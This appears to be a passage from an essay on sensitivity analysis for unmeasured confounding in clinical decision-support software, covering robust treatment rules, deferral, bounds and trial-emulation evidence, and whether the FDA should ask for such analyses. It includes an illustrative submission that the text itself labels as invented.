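For the older patients, these formulas give 45% to 70% on A and 55% to 77.5% on B, so either drug could be better. The intervals don't account for chance error, which would widen them.

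### Recommend, defer or keep to current care

When the whole interval favours one drug, the tool can recommend it. When the interval includes zero, the tool can defer to the clinician or keep to current care, such as the drug a guideline lists first. Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues (2021) use a rule of this kind in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding*, treating a patient only if even the worst case within the assumed confounding favours treatment and otherwise falling back on a default. They suggest that deferring could also mean collecting data on more similar patients or recording more confounders.

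Deferral can improve the worst case for patients as a whole. In the example, 62.5% of patients responded under the doctors' own prescribing. The next table compares three policies with that figure, assuming that doctors would treat any patients deferred to them as before.

| Policy | Estimated gain with no unmeasured confounder | Possible gain if Lambda is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | +7.5 points | −5 to +15 |
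| A for younger patients, B for older ones | +12.5 points | 0 to +19 |
| A for younger patients, older ones left to their doctors | +10 points | +5 to +12.5 |

Deferring on older patients lowers the estimated gain by 2.5 points but guarantees a gain of at least 5 points if Lambda is no more than 2.

There is also a clinical argument for deferring to the doctor when the missing factor is one the doctor can see but the software can't, such as frailty. A fixed default leaves that information out, but it is safer when the hidden factor influenced earlier doctors and shouldn't guide treatment, such as how insistently patients asked for a drug.

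### Rules that do no worse than current care

A developer can also build the protection into how the software learns its rule. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) does this by comparing each candidate rule with a baseline, such as treating nobody. For each rule, the method finds the patient weights, among those Lambda allows, that make the rule look worst against the baseline. It then picks the rule with the best worst case. The baseline's loss against itself is zero, so the method returns the baseline if every alternative might do harm. With enough data, the chosen rule does no worse than the baseline as long as the real confounding is within the assumed limit.

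Kallus and Zhou tested this on hormone replacement therapy, using the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a randomised trial side by side. Women on the therapy had 40–50% less coronary heart disease in the observational study but more in the trial.

Kallus and Zhou used the method to learn rules from 48,458 women in the observational study, then evaluated those rules on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was partly artificial. It was systolic blood pressure minus a bonus for treated women, which represented relief of menopausal symptoms. They varied the bonus from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

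- With a small bonus, treatment was bad for almost everyone. Standard methods still recommended it to some women and did harm, while the robust method treated nobody.
- With a bonus of 0.93, standard methods still did harm, but the robust method improved on treating nobody for some values of Lambda. In this middle range it tended to select younger women.
- With a large bonus, treatment was good for almost everyone. The robust method was too cautious and did worse than a standard method that ignored confounding.

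This is unusually good evidence because a randomised trial checked rules learned from data with real confounding. It also shows that a rule guaranteed to do no worse than current care will sometimes withhold a treatment that works. A developer can't tell from the records alone which of the three situations applies.

In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) replace the search over weights with a formula for the worst case, which makes learning more stable and the bounds narrower. In simulations with a true Lambda of 6, their treatment rules improved on random treatment by 0.89 units, compared with 0.40 for Kallus and Zhou's method and at most 0.18 for standard methods. When confounding was mild, with a true Lambda of 2, the standard methods did better, improving on random treatment by about 1.3 units compared with 1.12 for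 Hess, Frauen and colleagues' rules.

Their method also has a different goal, which is to maximise the worst-case outcome rather than the worst-case improvement over a baseline. The two goals lead to different advice for the older patients in the example, although Hess and colleagues describe them as equivalent. The worst-case response rate is 55% on B and 45% on A, so a tool with the first goal recommends B. But if current care is A, switching to B could lower the response rate by 15 percentage points, so a tool with the second goal recommends staying on A. A manufacturer that calls its software "robust to confounding" should therefore state which goal it used.

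Hess and colleagues also used a randomised stroke trial with four options: aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then hid the blood pressure variable. Their method learned the best rule of those compared, and it performed best with Lambda set to 24. But if the four groups were equally large, these deletions create confounding with a Lambda of at most about 3, far below the setting that worked best, so the experiment gives little guidance on how to choose Lambda.

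### Similar patients and a single person

The intervals so far describe the average effect among patients who share the same recorded characteristics. Jesson and colleagues use neural networks to estimate such intervals for patients with many recorded characteristics. They let the weight of each earlier patient vary between 1/(Λe) + 1 − 1/Λ and Λ/e + 1 − Λ, where e is the probability of the treatment that patient received, and find the lowest and highest weighted averages. This method is slightly more cautious than the calculation above, because it doesn't require the weights to add up to the actual number of patients. For the younger patients, it gives an advantage of 10 to 64 points instead of 15 to 55.

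A patient's own response can differ from the average. In the younger group, 40% would respond to B, so at most 60% can gain from taking A instead. Even if these figures came from a perfect randomised trial, no analysis of them alone could show with 90% confidence that a particular younger patient will benefit from taking A instead of B, although A is clearly the better choice.

Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) address this harder question in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*. Their method predicts a range for the outcome a person would have had under the other treatment, and sets the width of the range by checking predictions on people whose data weren't used to fit the model. It then raises Lambda until the range no longer rules out a zero effect. The value at which this happens, which they call the Γ-value, is specific to that person.

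They applied the method to a study of a school programme intended to change students' mindset, with academic performance as the outcome. The table shows the share of about 2,250 treated students for whom two versions of the method found a benefit at 90% confidence.

| Assumed Lambda | Students with a detected benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 (no unmeasured confounding) | 20% |
| 2 | 7–10% |
| 3 | 4–7% |

Even these figures may be too favourable. The method guarantees that at most 10% of students both fail to benefit and get a positive result, if the assumed Lambda is large enough. At a Lambda of 2, no more than 10% got a positive result, so all of those results could be errors and the guarantee would still hold. In simulations, Jin and colleagues found no such errors among positive results, and they planned a separate method for controlling errors in a selected group.

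A clinical tool would also have less information. The students had already taken part in the programme, so the method had to predict only one missing outcome. A new patient has taken neither drug, so the tool must predict both outcomes, which makes the range wider.

### Treatment in several stages

Many hospital decisions are sequential. A doctor treating sepsis may decide every four hours whether to give a drug that raises blood pressure, and each decision depends on how the patient responded to earlier ones. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also by Kallus and Zhou, extends the marginal sensitivity model to sequential policies by limiting the odds of each action in each patient state.

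Small amounts of confounding can compound quickly. Suppose treatment and no treatment are equally likely given the recorded data at each decision, and Lambda is 1.2. After one decision, the weights of two similar patients can differ by a factor of 1.2. After six decisions, or one day, they can differ by a factor of 1.2 to the sixth power, or about 3. With a Lambda of 2, the factor would be 64, and the bounds would be almost useless. But if the unmeasured confounder affects only the first decision, for instance because the doctor judged how ill the patient looked on arrival, the factor stays at 1.2. A developer should therefore ask clinicians when the unrecorded information influences treatment, as well as how strongly.

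In *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Alvarez and Ferrando (2026) limit how long confounding lasts instead of how strong it is. They assume that a hidden factor affects one treatment decision and the patient's next recorded state, and affects anything later only through that state. A brief flare of symptoms might fit this assumption. The calculation starts at the last decision, finds the lowest and highest expected outcome for each state, and works backwards to the first. A tool can then choose the treatment with the best worst case at each stage.

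This approach needs no Lambda, but Alvarez and Ferrando exclude persistent factors, so it doesn't suit chronic frailty, which would influence every decision. The bounds can also be wide because the approach doesn't limit the strength of the confounding. If half of the patients in a given state got the treatment at the last decision, and either result is possible for the others, the bounds on a yes-or-no outcome are 50 percentage points apart. Alvarez and Ferrando also treat the distribution of the data as known, so their bounds don't account for chance error.

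### Risk scores when treatment hides the outcome

The same calculation can help evaluate a risk score that doesn't recommend a treatment. Suppose a sepsis score flags 100 patients and predicts that 30% of them would develop septic shock under standard care. Sixty get standard care, and 18 of them develop shock. Doctors give the other 40 early treatment.

With Lambda at 2, their risk under standard care could have been from 15% to 60%, or 6 to 24 patients. The total for the 100 flagged patients is between 24 and 42, so the prediction of 30% is consistent with the data, but a prediction of 50% would not be. If the hospital is confident that its doctors treated the patients who looked sicker, the range narrows to between 30 and 42.

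The true-positive rate becomes a range too. Suppose that all 900 unflagged patients got standard care and 9 of them developed shock. The score then flagged between 24 of 33 cases and 42 of 51, or 73% to 82%. An analyst who left out the 40 treated patients would get 18 of 27, or 67%, which is below that range. For the monitors that Feng and colleagues designed, such a range could show how much an alarm, or the absence of one, depends on assumptions about confounding.

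### How wide the bounds are on real data

Without an assumed limit on confounding, records alone can't show that a new treatment rule is better than current care. *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on a rule's clinical utility, the change in average outcome if everyone followed it. When a rule is compared with current care on a yes-or-no outcome, the paper's formula gives bounds whose width equals the share of patients whose actual treatment differed from the rule's advice. The paper describes the width as one, or 100 percentage points, which is true of a comparison between two rules that always disagree. Half of the patients in the two-drug example got the recommended drug, so the gain could be anywhere from −25 to +25 points. The bounds always include zero, however many records the developer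 has.

The bounds narrow if the data contain an instrument, a factor that affects the outcome only through its effect on which treatment people get. Hruza and colleagues used a trial of 640 infants at high risk of peanut allergy, in which the instrument was random assignment to eat or avoid peanut, and some families didn't follow their assignment. Compared with avoidance for all, giving peanut to every child would reduce allergy by 11 to 15 percentage points. A second rule set the dose according to a skin test, and the bounds on its effect ran from a 16-point reduction to a 23-point increase. The trial had randomised whether children should eat peanut but not how much, which probably explains why the value of tailoring the dose remained uncertain.

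When researchers do assume a Lambda, even a small value can be enough to remove an effect. Baitairian and colleagues developed bounds for survival outcomes and applied them to two well-known datasets. The first covered 5,735 intensive care patients, and those who had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart were less likely to survive 30 days. The critical value, the Lambda at which the bounds first included the possibility of no effect, was 1.15 with an earlier method and 1.2 with the new one. As a benchmark, the team measured how much leaving out each recorded characteristic changed the odds of treatment. The median was 1.63, and only eight characteristics were below the critical value, so an unrecorded factor of ordinary strength could explain the result.

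The second dataset covered 686 women with breast cancer, some of whom took tamoxifen as well as chemotherapy. The advantage of tamoxifen at five years could disappear at a Lambda of 1.35 with the earlier method, and at 1.47 or 1.58 with two versions of the new one. Tumour size alone had a strength of about 2.05. Randomised trials have shown that adding tamoxifen to chemotherapy does help, so an effect can be real even when a low critical value means that the records can't establish it.

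Both results are averages over all patients. A tool that divided 686 women into subgroups would base each recommendation on far fewer patients and would have more chance error, in addition to the uncertainty shown by the bounds.

Patients who drop out of a study are another source of uncertainty. Baitairian and colleagues assume that the unmeasured confounder doesn't affect who drops out. *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (Wang, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for dropout that is related to survival. For each treatment, the width of the bounds is the share of patients who drop out multiplied by their longest plausible average survival after dropping out. If 40% of each group drop out and could live up to three more months on average, the width is 1.2 months for each treatment and 2.4 months for the difference between them. If a cancer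 tool recommended a treatment because it predicted two extra months of life, dropout alone could make that recommendation uncertain.

### Choosing Lambda and finding comparable patients

The tool's recommendation can depend on the choice of Lambda. In the two-drug example, the tool would recommend B to older patients if its developer assumed a Lambda of 1.3, but would defer at 1.4. Kallus and Zhou suggest testing each learned rule under a range of confounding strengths. In the hormone study, leaving out one recorded characteristic at a time mostly changed the odds of treatment by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age had a larger effect. A rule trained with Lambda at 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value was 1.1 to 1.2, while a rule trained at 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if confounding was weaker. This approach is useful for seeing the trade-off, but like other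 benchmarks, it fails if a hidden factor is as strong as age.

Setting Lambda too low seems to be worse than setting it too high. Jesson and colleagues simulated rules with assumed and true Lambdas of about 1.6, 2.7 and 4.5, and measured how far each rule fell short of the best possible one. When the true value was 4.5, assuming 1.6 raised the shortfall from 0.13 to 3.99. When the true value was 1.6, assuming 4.5 raised it only from 0.07 to 0.38. The default in that simulation was to leave people untreated, so excessive caution would do more harm where current care is poor.

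Raising Lambda does not make up for a lack of comparable patients. Suppose that doctors had given A to 190 of 200 younger patients, and that 4 of the 10 on B responded. The estimated advantage of A is still 40 points, and the interval at a Lambda of 2 widens only from 15–55 to about 11–60. But with 10 patients, the true response rate on B could easily be anywhere from 17% to 69%, and the interval does not reflect this uncertainty. A tool that reports only the Lambda interval could look most precise for the patients with the least data. Jesson and colleagues found that bounds based only on the sensitivity model became meaningless for kinds of people who were missing from the data. They train several neural networks and widen the interval where the networks' predictions differ, which tends to happen where data are sparse.

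None of these studies tested its method in software that doctors were using. The experiments used simulations, existing datasets and trials to which researchers had added artificial confounding or outcomes. They don't show how many patients a working product would defer on, or whether doctors would choose well for those patients. Doctors might also treat "no recommendation" as a sign that the two drugs are equally good, when it means only that the software can't determine from the records which is better.

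## Should product evidence include sensitivity analysis for confounding?

The argument for putting such an analysis in a marketing submission has five premises:

1. Some CDS products make claims that are true only if a treatment effect is real.
2. Part of the evidence for those claims is not randomised.
3. Nobody can verify from the data that there is no unmeasured confounding.
4. A sensitivity analysis shows how much confounding would reverse a recommendation.
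5. The FDA's request for robustness to foreseeable changes, or its guidance on real-world evidence, already gives such an analysis a place.

The first three premises hold up well. The fourth holds only if the manufacturer commits to a range of confounding beforehand. The fifth is only partly true, but it concerns what the FDA can ask for under its current documents, so its weakness doesn't affect the scientific case.

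### Products that claim a treatment effect

Most AI devices on the American market make no claim about which treatment works. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that 78% of the devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025 were in radiology. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a registered trial. Of those trials, 27 concerned diagnosis or screening and three concerned treatment. If the FDA asked every manufacturer for a sensitivity analysis for confounding, most would have no claimed treatment effect to analyse.

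This is a good reason to limit the request to products that make a treatment claim, but such claims can be easy to overlook. A sepsis score that only estimates risk makes no treatment claim. If its developer adds the line "consider a second steroid", the product implies that the steroid helps. Díaz and colleagues describe the kind of evidence that might support that line, an observational study of patients with septic shock. The rate of death or discharge to hospice was 3.7 percentage points lower among patients who got fludrocortisone as well as hydrocortisone than among those who got hydrocortisone alone. A confounder that changed the likelihood of both the treatment and the outcome by 37% could explain away this difference. Confounding that strong is plausible in intensive care, where doctors judge at the bedside how ill a patient is and don't record everything they see.

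### Randomised trials of decision support

A randomised trial would answer the question better. Critics could reasonably worry that if the FDA accepted sensitivity analyses, manufacturers would use them as a cheaper substitute for trials.

Trials of this software are feasible. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found 54 randomised trials of AI in real care settings up to January 2026, including 15 of predictive or decision support tools. Of the 54 trials, 40 had positive results. Results were more mixed in the 15 decision support trials, where success depended on how well the tool fitted into clinicians' work.

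But few of the products that reach the FDA have this kind of evidence. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 devices and found that six included data from a randomised trial and three included patient outcomes. A review of 903 devices, cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, found that 2% of the clinical investigations were randomised. Abulibdeh and colleagues found three devices whose trials had a patient-centred main endpoint, such as death or serious illness. Their count may be too low, because they searched for trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and could have missed any that began after clearance. The evidence outside the FDA's files is only a little better. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found 11 studies, five of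 which reported patient outcomes.

A trial of the tool might not settle the treatment claim either. Suppose a trial randomly assigns some clinics to use the two-drug tool, and their patients do better overall. The tool's advice could still have helped younger patients and harmed older ones. To check each piece of advice, the manufacturer would have to randomise enough patients in each group between the two drugs.

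Many treatment claims will therefore rest on patient records for some time. If the FDA makes sensitivity analysis a condition for relying on non-randomised evidence, it will be easier to address the worry that the analysis could become a cheap substitute for trials. A manufacturer with a suitable randomised comparison wouldn't need the analysis, and one whose result failed it would have to run a trial or narrow its claim.

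### How often studies of records agree with trials

Someone could accept that unmeasured confounding can't be ruled out and still doubt that it matters much. If careful studies of records usually reach the same answer as randomised trials, good design may be enough protection.

RCT-DUPLICATE, a Harvard project, tested this by using insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised trials of medicines (Wang and Schneeweiss, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). For each trial, the team applied the same entry criteria to the claims data, tried to balance the treatment groups on more than 100 characteristics, and registered its protocol before comparing outcomes. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later pooled 106 pairs of trials and imitations, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE.

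| | Pairs | Correlation between the effects | Pairs whose difference could be chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Close imitation of the trial's design | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Less close imitation | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Close imitation of the trial's design | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |
| Less close imitation | 44 | Not reported | 68% |

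These results are better than many sceptics would have predicted, but the RCT-DUPLICATE team divided its pairs into close and less close imitations only afterwards, so the 0.93 may overstate the agreement. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, a broader comparison that didn't require studies to imitate a trial, is less encouraging. It found a small average difference between observational studies and trials, but 43% of the individual differences were extreme. In 18% of comparisons, the two kinds of study differed significantly and found effects in opposite directions.

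Confounding is only one reason a trial and a claims study can disagree. For one chronic lung disease treatment, the hazard ratio (similar to a risk ratio, but based on when events happen) was 0.85 in the trial, favouring the treatment, and 1.13 in the claims data, which went against it. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual maintenance medicine when they were randomised, which rarely happens in ordinary care. Slides from Duke-Margolis' *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) show how much this can matter, with an example in which 38% of patients had been on triple therapy beforehand. A follow-up study, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, explored such differences across the project, and Wang and colleagues report that three of them explained a substantial part of the variation: starting treatment in hospital, stopping earlier treatment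 at randomisation, and drugs whose effects take time to appear. A sensitivity analysis for confounding wouldn't detect any of these, because they make the trial and the claims study answer different questions.

In three of the diabetes trials, however, the team expected confounding in advance. These trials compared a drug with placebo, but claims data contain no placebo patients, so the team used patients on a much cheaper class of older drugs instead. Those patients probably differed in wealth from patients on the trial drug, and claims data record wealth poorly. The trials found hazard ratios for cardiovascular events of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00, or practically no effect. The claims data gave 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81, all statistically significant in the drug's favour.

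Two of those three pairs still count as agreement on every measure the project used. Counting them as agreement makes sense if the question is whether the drug is safe enough, since most of the 32 trials set out to show only that a drug was no worse than its comparator. But the two-drug tool has to name the better drug, and agreement on these measures doesn't show that it would choose correctly. On this evidence, the tool would have recommended the newer drug in all three cases because of an advantage that the trials didn't find.

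The project also worked in favourable conditions. The team chose trials whose key confounders it could measure, and 30 of the 32 trials had already finished. It predicted the other two correctly, but two is a small number. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came before the trial. Those studies overstated the effect on mortality, with an average ratio of 1.31 between the two estimates. A manufacturer comparing drugs that nobody has compared in a trial would also be making its estimate before any trial result exists.

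Such a manufacturer can check its records against an existing trial, perhaps of drug A against placebo, and then apply the same design to the new comparison. If the check succeeded, it would add some confidence, but doctors may choose between A and B for different reasons than they choose between A and nothing, so premise 3 still holds.

### The missing pass mark

No sensitivity parameter has an agreed threshold that separates real effects from false ones. RCT-DUPLICATE is an unusually clear example because the right answers are known from trials. The table compares two of its diabetes studies, with E-values calculated from the published figures by treating hazard ratios as risk ratios.

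| | LEADER | SAVOR-TIMI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio in the randomised trial | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) |
| Claims data before adjustment | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Claims data after adjustment | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) | 0.81 (0.76–0.86) |
| E-value for the estimate | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| E-value for the confidence limit | 1.56 | 1.60 |

The LEADER trial found a real benefit, but the SAVOR-TIMI trial found none. The E-values for the two apparent benefits are almost identical, and slightly higher for the false one. With almost any E-value threshold, both would have passed or both would have failed.

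The two studies differed in what researchers knew about the patients. SAVOR-TIMI was one of the three comparisons with a cheaper class of drugs, so the researchers could name wealth as the likely confounder. A reviewer could then ask how strong it would have to be to explain the newer drug's advantage. If wealthier patients were twice as common among users of the newer drug, a 1.6-fold difference in cardiovascular risk between richer and poorer patients could explain all of it. That seems quite possible, so the reviewer should not have relied on the result.

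Sensitivity analysis for confounding is useful when it is tied to a named confounder and a plausible range, and nearly useless when it gives only a number. For this reason, Díaz and colleagues recommend parameters with a clear scientific meaning, such as the spontaneous recovery rate in their Chagas study. They contrast it with an analysis of blood pressure drugs whose conclusion depended on whether an adjusted odds ratio of 1.01 per unit of blood pressure was plausible, which few doctors could judge.

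Sensitivity analysis for confounding has no universal threshold, but that isn't unusual in device regulation. The FDA could let manufacturers propose and justify a range for confounding, as it does with performance goals for sepsis software.

A harder problem is that manufacturers could choose whichever method makes their product look best. In the frailty example, the same data give an E-value of 3.7 and a critical Lambda of 2.13, and a manufacturer could report only the one that looks more favourable. Manufacturers also have a choice of methods for estimating the treatment effect, before any sensitivity analysis. When Faries and colleagues analysed one simulated dataset in four standard ways, the estimated benefit of a treatment with no effect ranged from 0.20 to 0.47 points on a pain scale.

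Manufacturers would find this much harder to do if they had to file the method, the suspected confounders and the range with the FDA before seeing any outcomes. The agency could also name one default method for each device type and let manufacturers add others. For software that advises individual patients, Lambda is the better default because it gives a threshold for each kind of patient. A default would suit some products badly, but it would let hospitals compare competing tools. Neither measure can make up for a badly designed study, as Díaz and colleagues warn about sensitivity analysis in general.

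### Is a hidden confounder a change in conditions?

In its lifecycle draft guidance, the FDA asks for robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". As ordinarily read, that phrase doesn't cover a hidden confounder. In the frailty example, the conclusion was wrong even without any change in data or conditions, because the original inference was faulty.

One reply is that releasing the tool is itself a foreseeable change in conditions, since the manufacturer wants doctors to follow the advice. In the frailty example, the death rate among patients who take the drug rises from 16% to 25% after release. On this view, a treatment recommendation has to be robust to its own adoption, and unmeasured confounding is one reason it might not be.

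This is statistically correct, but one sentence in a draft is not enough to support it as a reading of the guidance. The sentence comes from a passage about testing a model on independent data, and post-release data don't exist when the manufacturer files its submission. A manufacturer that had tested its model with noise, missing values and data from new hospitals could fairly say that it had done what the FDA asked.

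The analysis fits better in the guidance on real-world evidence, which at least expects companies to assess confounding, though not to calculate its possible effect. Premise 5 is therefore true only in that a manufacturer may submit the analysis and a reviewer may ask for it. If the FDA wants to see the analysis regularly, it will have to put that expectation in writing.

### The least burdensome principle

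Since 1997 Congress has told the FDA to take the least burdensome approach to reviewing devices before sale. The FDA's *The Least Burdensome Provisions* (2019) defines this as the "minimum amount of information necessary to adequately address a relevant regulatory question", obtained efficiently and at the right time. The guidance distinguishes information the FDA needs from information that is only "nice to know", and a manufacturer could object that a sensitivity analysis for confounding is the second kind.

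The manufacturer's objection would be right for a sepsis score that makes no treatment claim, but it is weak for the two-drug tool, because whether drug A works better is the main regulatory question about that product. Under the statute, the least burdensome provisions don't change the standards for approval or substantial equivalence, and the FDA adds that its requirement for valid scientific evidence also remains. The agency also lists real-world evidence among the sources of data that can be less burdensome than a traditional study. A manufacturer that relies on records has already saved the cost of a trial, and the sensitivity calculation uses data it already has. The expensive part is learning about the confounder, for instance by reviewing charts, and even that usually costs far less than a trial.

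The principle applies more strongly in a 510(k). When a new device differs technologically from its predicate, the FDA may request only the information it needs to decide whether the two are substantially equivalent. If the predicate reached the market without a sensitivity analysis, a later manufacturer can ask why its own product needs one. The FDA would do better to decide whether to require the analysis when it first classifies a device type.

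The guidance also encourages the FDA to accept postmarket data in place of some premarket data. That works poorly here because once doctors follow the tool's advice, new records contain little information about the drug the tool advises against.

### Software that would escape

A request for sensitivity analysis in marketing submissions would not cover software that needs no submission. The two-drug tool might avoid review by ranking both drugs and explaining the ranking, and a demanding evidence rule would give its manufacturer one more reason to design it that way. Models that hospitals build for themselves often avoid review too. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models developed and used in academic medical centres, which would neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts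 interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the idea.

Some decision support software is exempt from FDA device regulation, which is a reason to extend sensitivity analysis to that software rather than drop it for devices. The FDA could add to its list of what exempt software should tell clinicians, recommending that software whose advice rests on non-randomised comparisons state how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to reverse that advice. Developers could ignore this recommendation, as they can the rest of the list, but hospitals could ask for the statement before they buy.

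### An illustrative submission for the two-drug tool

What follows is an invented illustration. The FDA has published no such template.

The manufacturer claims the tool identifies which of two approved drugs is more likely to produce a response within 12 weeks. Its evidence comes from the records of 16,000 patients, divided by age and earlier treatment into four equal groups. In each group, 2,000 patients took drug A and 2,000 took drug B.

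Before anyone looks at the outcomes, the manufacturer names frailty as the main suspected confounder and reviews a random sample of charts. The sample is too small to correct the estimate for each group, but it shows that knowing how frail patients are changes their odds of getting drug A by a factor of at most 1.5. The manufacturer sets the maximum Lambda at 2, to allow for factors that the charts also miss, and discusses the plan with the FDA through a Q-Submission. The analysis then gives these results:

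| Patients | Response on A | Response on B | Better drug in the records | Lambda at which the advantage could be zero | What the tool displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no earlier treatment | 84% | 34% | A | 4.1 | A |
| Younger, earlier treatment | 76% | 46% | A | 2.25 | A |
| Older, earlier treatment | 58% | 74% | B | 1.6 | No recommendation |
| Older, no earlier treatment | 62% | 66% | B | 1.1 | No recommendation |

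The submission reports the share of recommendations that confounding could reverse: 25% at a Lambda of 1.5, 50% at 2 and 75% at 3. A reviewer who thinks the manufacturer's limit is too generous can see what share could be reversed under a stricter one.

Under the deferral rule, the tool recommends a drug only if its advantage stays above zero at a Lambda of 2, after an allowance for chance. For younger patients with earlier treatment, the worst case at that Lambda is an advantage of 4.5 percentage points. The allowance for chance reduces this to about 1 point, so the drug narrowly passes. With 500 patients on each drug instead of 2,000, the allowance would be large enough to make the tool defer.

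The labelling states that the evidence comes from patients whose doctors chose their treatment, and that the advice assumes no unrecorded factor, such as frailty, more than doubles or halves a patient's odds of getting either drug. It also warns that "no recommendation" doesn't mean the drugs are equally good.

To monitor the tool, the manufacturer tracks how often it defers and whether patients who follow its advice respond as often as predicted. The manufacturer can learn more from a trial in the patients on whom the tool defers, whom doctors could ethically assign at random because nobody knows which drug suits them better. If the difference in the records is real, a trial of about 270 older patients with earlier treatment would have an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial in older patients without earlier treatment would need about 4,500 for the same chance, so the manufacturer might sensibly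 leave the choice of drug for them to doctors permanently.

### Required, recommended or left to the manufacturer

| Option | What the FDA would have to do | Effect on a sepsis score with no treatment claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required for all CDS devices | Write special controls for each device type, or a new regulation | An analysis with no treatment effect to analyse | Hard to reconcile with the least burdensome principle |
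| Recommended for causal claims only | Add a passage to guidance | None | A manufacturer may decline |
| Left to the manufacturer | Nothing | None | Manufacturers can report the analysis only when it looks good |

Manufacturers currently choose whether to include sensitivity analysis for confounding in their product evidence. If VanderWeele and Mathur are right that researchers report E-values mainly when the values are large, manufacturers have a stronger motive than researchers to do the same.

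Requiring sensitivity analysis for confounding for every CDS device would do more harm than good in most cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, commenting on the FDA's plans for generative AI, warned that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. A blanket rule on confounding would be poorly calibrated because it would add work for makers of image-reading software without making anyone safer.

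The best option for now is for the FDA to recommend sensitivity analysis for confounding only for products that claim or imply that one treatment is better than another and support the claim with non-randomised data. A recommendation is not binding, but a manufacturer that declines to follow it has to persuade a reviewer in some other way that its evidence is valid. The FDA could also change a recommendation as it learns more, whereas a binding rule might fix in law a method that nobody has yet tried in clinical use.

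The case for a requirement is stronger when the FDA first classifies a type of device that chooses between treatments. The FDA could then write a special control for that type alone, requiring a preset range for confounding, a deferral rule, and a public statement of how many recommendations could reverse within the range. Every later product of that type, including those cleared through a 510(k), would have to meet the same control.
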